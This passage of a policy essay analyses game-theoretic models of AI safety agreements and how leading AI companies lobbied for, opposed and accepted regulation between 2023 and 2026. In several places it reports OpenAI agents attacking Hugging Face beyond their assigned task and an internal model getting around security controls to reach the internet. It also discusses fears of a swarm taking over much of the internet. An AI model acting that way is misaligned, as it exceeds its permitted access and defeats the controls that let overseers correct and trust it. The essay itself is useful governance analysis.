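| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader has a 60 percent share of strategic control instead of half | 2.9 |
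| The leader could also cheat faster as its chips accumulate | 12.4 |

The last two rows matter most for a developer that has pulled far ahead. If the leader has more of the control, the follower gains less from the agreement and is more tempted to cheat. The main case assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If the leader's growing stock of chips shortens that response time, and 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive lead, the agreement fails six and a half months earlier.

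These dates depend on payoffs and a price of monitoring that Gan chose, so they aren't forecasts. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The dates also depend heavily on how dangerous a race would be. If a race carries the 80 percent chance of catastrophe that Gan's scenario implies, the leader wouldn't dare restart its programme in the first six months, so the threat to restart wouldn't deter the follower. The agreement could then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

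The effect of growing computing power is more robust than the dates. An inspection schedule that is adequate when a rule begins may be too slow two years later, even if the developer has obeyed the rule and its models haven't improved. Inspections would have to become more frequent or detect breaches faster as the developer acquired chips. Otherwise the rule would have to limit chips too, because in Gan's model the time needed to catch up stops shrinking if computing power stops growing.

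### Whether anyone can become that strong

Some people think no rule can bind a developer or state that can defeat every enforcer, because it would keep the rule only if it wanted to. Patell and Guest accept that a state with such an advantage might outgrow the international system and stop caring what other states think of it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a country with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. If this view is right, the only useful rules are those that stop anyone from getting that far ahead.

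Others doubt that such superiority can arise. A state that wanted to dominate a nuclear-armed rival would have to be confident of preventing nearly all retaliation, because even a few surviving weapons could destroy its cities. Patell and Guest cite a forthcoming study in which Coates considers this unlikely even for the only country with powerful AI. Superiority may also be temporary. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and it didn't stop the Soviet Union from taking control of much of eastern Europe.

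It is even harder to see how a company could overpower its own government. It has no army, and the police can arrest its staff and seize its data centres. It could more plausibly gain so much influence over officials that they stopped enforcing the rules against it. This would not require a decisive military advantage, so doubts about such an advantage are less reassuring about companies than about states.

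A rule can be useful even if it would no longer bind a developer that gained decisive superiority, as long as that outcome isn't too likely. Suppose the leader in the two-period example may become strong enough next year to ignore every penalty and take all 100. Otherwise, its chance of winning a fight will be 80 percent, as before. To keep the rival from striking, the leader must promise it more in the case where the promise still binds.

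If the chance of becoming unstoppable is 20 percent, the leader must promise 47.5 instead of 38, and the penalty for breaking the promise must be at least 31.5. At 50 percent, it must promise 76, with a penalty of at least 60. Above 62 percent, even promising all 100 isn't enough if the two still split this year's 20 equally. A developer trying to reassure others therefore weakens its case when it tells investors that it will soon be impossible to catch.

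## What developers have asked for and what they have done

A developer's statements are weaker evidence of what it expects to gain from rules than what it spends, gives up or lets outsiders see. It can tell investors that no rival will catch up and tell Congress that it needs restraining, and neither statement commits it to much. Since 2023, the leading American developers have fought some rules and asked for others, and a few have limited themselves before their rivals did.

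### Promises and opposition, 2023 to 2025

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. A month later, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the EU's AI Act, partly by arguing that general-purpose models like its own should not automatically count as high-risk. In May 2025, Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

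In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. For example, they promised to test models before release, protect model weights and report publicly on what their models could do. Nine more companies joined over the next year. Nobody could penalise a company for breaking these commitments.

Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored all 16 companies on public evidence in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments, because it could protect its weights well and publish nothing about it, but commitments that outsiders can't check do little to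 earn their trust.

The companies had more to lose from bills. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and would have exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked legislators to remove most of the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After legislators weakened the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

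A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the milder disclosure law, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it and asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already joined certain federal or European schemes.

### From disclosure to binding rules

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei explained that Anthropic had asked for so little until then because the dangers in 2023 and 2024 were too uncertain for anyone to write good rules against them. The company had therefore supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. He now wanted "more serious and binding regulation". Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could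 block or reverse a release. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four dangers and protect companies against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

Anthropic was now asking for a federal power to act before harm occurred, though two years earlier it had tried to stop California from doing so. The company may have become more worried as its models improved, or it may have preferred a single federal regulator to a state one.

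That month, five days after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, Amodei and Demis Hassabis addressed heads of state at a lunch during the G7 summit in France. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports, citing CNBC's source, that Amodei wanted countries to cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips, and to exclude China. By mid-July, Altman and Hassabis had published plans too. *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and a single body to set standards, but disagreed about how much power the government should have. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aircraft, that could block a release.

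OpenAI asked for binding federal rules on 9 September. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and urged Congress to act before it adjourned in December, NDTV reports. OpenAI wanted common testing standards, independent assessment, stricter cybersecurity and mandatory reports of serious incidents. It also endorsed four California bills, including some it had lobbied against, and admitted that it had previously declined to support some of these measures.

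Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their assigned task. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would accept embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require other developers to do the same. Altman agreed with the general idea within hours, and OpenAI later made the same commitment on evaluators.

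### The White House accord

On 29 September, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the agreement's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

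The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. But *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord created no new legal requirements. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, so a company can choose an auditor it expects to be lenient, and an auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient. The text does allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026).

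A company could sign this accord because it feared catastrophe or because it wanted to head off a stricter law. All the companies signed on the same day, so none accepted a burden before its rivals. The accord is therefore poor evidence of any signatory's motives, though it may still make the companies more careful.

### Three appeals on one day

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, was the most detailed of the three. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles for a law covering companies with models at or near the frontier:

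1. They would assess the risks before training a new frontier model and before using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or licensed outsiders would test and audit the models, and the authorities could block release, training or internal use.
3. Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors, and the agency could extend the wait.
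5. The authorities could stop the training or use of a model that reached a given level of capability without matching safety and security.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that, for the last principle, Amodei also considered capping the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, but preferred safety standards tied to capability. Like the risk ceiling in Gan's comparison of rules, such standards would make a developer's delay harder to predict than a cap on computing power would. They would also give the developer more room to argue that its models already met them.

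Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, starting with people's ability to monitor what a model is doing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and will publish its own results despite their commercial sensitivity. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

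According to the memo, OpenAI wants these standards to be common because more cautious companies would otherwise be at "a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*). But UA.News notes that Altman and Brockman did not define a role for the government or name a penalty for breaking the rules. In this respect the memo is weaker than OpenAI's request in September for a binding law.

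According to VandeHei and Allen, Hassabis endorsed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. He said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right", a statement that doesn't commit Google DeepMind to anything specific.

| Date | Request or pledge | Whom it would bind | Who would enforce it | Did the company go first? |
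|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Signatories | Nobody | No, seven companies began together |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's mandatory testing | Developers above a compute threshold | Government, with official or licensed testers | Partly, since leading developers already used outside testers |
| 9 September | OpenAI's federal rules | Builders of the most powerful models | Federal government | No |
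| 12 September | Embedded evaluators | Every frontier developer | Evaluators report; governments would make it compulsory | Yes, Anthropic |
| 29 September | White House accord | Six signatories | Each company's board and chosen auditor | No |
| 30 November | Anthropic's five principles | Developers at or near the frontier | A federal agency, with states free to do more | Partly |
| 30 November | OpenAI's limits on superintelligence | All frontier developers | Not stated | Partly, by publishing perplexity |
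| 30 November | Global pact backed by Hassabis | Countries and, through them, developers | Not stated | No |

None of these appeals had produced a new law by 2 December. Three bills that Amodei supported were the closest. They would tighten export controls on chips and similar technology, which would restrict chip sellers and foreign buyers rather than Anthropic. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that lawmakers were negotiating to include them in a defence bill that must pass before the end of the year.

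The Democrats' large gains in November's midterm elections also make a safety law more likely. Some lawmakers want to go much further than the companies. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### Limits that companies accepted alone

Anthropic began carrying out its promise about evaluators on 15 October, about a month after making it. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk teams. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can remove some material, such as customer data and details of how its models are built.

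According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic also uses Accenture, a consultancy that sells services built on Claude and so has more reason than METR to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

This arrangement takes up staff time and puts Anthropic at risk of embarrassment and of losing secrets. thezvi thinks these burdens have already limited the promise. In his view, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives evaluators the full access an employee has, because protecting intellectual property makes this expensive and annoying. The evaluators can't halt a training run themselves, because their job, as Amodei defined it in September, is to check, report and help assess.

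Anthropic also postponed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, from November to January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Epoch AI found that the median leading model stays on top for only about seven weeks, which supports his view. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. It is also testing its 14-day wait before new frontier models work on their successors.

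But the delay costs less than six weeks of business. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that smaller research projects continue and that Anthropic released two new frontier models in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

In Gan's model of three evenly matched labs, a lab that finishes six weeks late while the others keep their pace loses about 3.8 percent of the expected value of its stake. If going at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the reduction in danger almost exactly offsets that loss. If the chance is 25 percent and nothing else changes, the lab recovers only about 0.8 percent and would need another reason to wait, such as a better reputation.

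OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after an internal model got around security controls to reach the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI said the pause had a "real competitive cost" but gave no figure in the published accounts. OpenAI may have had little choice, because a second security failure could have brought lawsuits or a government order. Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. If so, the delay is better evidence than OpenAI's pause of what a company would do when nobody is forcing it.

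Amodei also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. thezvi accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't. Outsiders could check how often Anthropic has made such sacrifices only if they knew which plans it rejected and what it expected to earn from them.

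### Money against rules, and developers that refused limits

Federal filings show that OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024. These totals cover everything a company lobbies on and don't separate support from opposition, so a larger total doesn't mean a company fought harder against safety rules.

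Election spending is easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes most state regulation of AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The committee chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's frontier AI law, as its first target. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

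Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped finance a campaign against a sponsor of binding rules about a year before he signed a memo calling for limits. He gave the money personally, and someone can oppose state laws while wanting a federal one. But OpenAI's requests for limits would be more convincing if he also funded a campaign to enact them.

Meta has been the most openly reluctant of the large American developers. In July 2025, it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the law. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta later set up its own political committee to support state candidates who favour lighter AI regulation. But its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed the September accord and called it "a significant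 positive step", presumably because it committed Meta to much less than a law would.

These refusals are evidence that if one company limits itself, at least one large competitor may not follow. That gives the other developers a reason to ask for a law, even if they would prefer a voluntary agreement.

### What the conduct reveals about motives

A company's statements are weak evidence because it can say what it likes and change its position later. Altman's position on licensing changed between 2023 and 2025, and OpenAI's position on binding rules had changed again by 2026. Constantin reported in July that Amodei had urged a coordinated pause, but in November Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He may have meant different kinds of pause, but a lawmaker who relied on either statement could easily have misunderstood what Anthropic would support.

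A costly act is stronger evidence of a company's motives because fewer motives would justify it. But it rules out a motive only if it costs more than the act would be worth to a company with that motive. Suppose a delay costs a company $3 million. The company will delay if it values the extra safety at $4 million. It will also delay if it doesn't care about safety but expects to gain $5 million from a better reputation. If the delay cost $10 million, neither motive would be enough by itself.

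A second example, also with invented figures, shows why one act can fit several explanations. Suppose four motives for a company seem equally likely, at 25 percent each: fear of catastrophe, a wish for trust, a wish to weaken competitors and a wish for protection from government. The company then lets outsiders publish criticism without its approval. It might do this half the time if driven by fear or a wish for trust, 30 percent of the time if it wanted protection from government, and 10 percent of the time if it wanted to weaken competitors. The probabilities of fear and a wish for trust then each rise to about 36 percent, while protection from government falls to 21 percent and weakening competitors to 7 percent. The act makes a wish to weaken competitors much less likely but doesn't help distinguish fear from a wish for trust.

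| Explanation | Conduct that fits it | Conduct that fits it less well |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of catastrophe | Anthropic's delay without an incident; moving staff to safety work | Continued releases of frontier models |
| Trust from customers and investors | Evaluators who can publish; OpenAI's perplexity figures | Announcing the delay only after Anthropic's share sale |
| Weaker competitors | Support for export controls and a coalition without China | Limits that Anthropic accepted alone |
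| Protection from government | OpenAI's change of position after its agents attacked Hugging Face; protection against arbitrary orders | Asking for a power to block one's own models |

Anthropic and OpenAI could fear catastrophe and still release models, because a company can lose by stopping alone. But their continued releases suggest that neither thinks its current products are dangerous enough to stop selling them. Employees may disagree. VandeHei and Allen report that some staff want their companies to stop training new models entirely.

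Investors have not visibly punished Anthropic for its caution. The company raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing on 19 November, after repeatedly warning buyers that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests. When it announced the delay 11 days later, its shares rose by at least 5 percent. But Amodei wrote in the same essay that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and shares in software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe fell. Investors may have bought Anthropic shares because of that ability, or because the price had fallen the previous week, rather than because of the delay.

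The timing of the announcement is ambiguous too. A company would have had a reason to announce the delay before selling its shares if it expected investors to welcome it, and to wait if it expected them to dislike it. Anthropic may also not have finished the essay.

A company might ask for export controls to protect its market, or because it believes, as Amodei says, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Both motives explain the request almost equally well, since the controls would slow Chinese competitors either way. Karpf points out that Anthropic was telling investors in August about a potential market of more than $30 trillion, so it also has a large commercial interest to protect.

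Wanting protection from government explains OpenAI's conduct better than Anthropic's. OpenAI asked for binding rules only after its agents had attacked another company and Congress had begun to discuss legislation. It had less to lose by then, because a company that expects a law can gain by helping to write it. Anthropic supported state laws while the White House opposed them, and it lost government business by refusing the Pentagon's terms. A company that mainly wanted officials to leave it alone would probably have avoided both disputes. But Anthropic also wants protection from arbitrary orders, and has said so publicly since June.

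Companies can also have several motives at once, and their managers, lobbyists and investors may want different things. After its draft bill leaked, Anthropic promised a revision that would address whether federal rules would override state laws, UA.News reports. A month later, Amodei published an essay whose proposals would let states go further in most areas. The essay may describe what he wanted all along, or the company may have changed its position because the draft was damaging its reputation.

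Anthropic faces a harder choice in January. Amodei has said the company will postpone pre-training again if its safety and security are not ready. If a rival has pulled ahead by then, a second delay would hurt Anthropic more than the first, and concern for its reputation would be a less likely motive.
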